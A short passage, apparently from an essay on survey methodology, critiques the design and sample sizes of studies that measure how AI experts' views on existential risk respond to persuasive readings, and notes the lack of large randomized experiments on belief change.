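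Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), had a better design. It randomly assigned each expert one of four readings: Stuart Russell on alignment, Bill Joy on the dangers of several technologies, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid near-future scenario, or a neutral article from *Wired*. But only about 110 people answered the survey, or about 27 per reading. An experiment needs about 1,600 people per group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, the size Coppock usually finds. None of the readings argued against the risk, so the experiment also couldn't test how worried experts respond to reassuring arguments.

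Nobody seems to have run a large experiment that randomly gives committed people on both sides strong evidence against their view and questions them again weeks later. The closest was an eight-week debate in 2023 between sceptics and people concerned about the risk, but it had only 22 participants and no control group. Recruiting enough researchers is feasible, since AI Impacts got answers from 2,778 in 2023, which would almost be enough to compare two groups.
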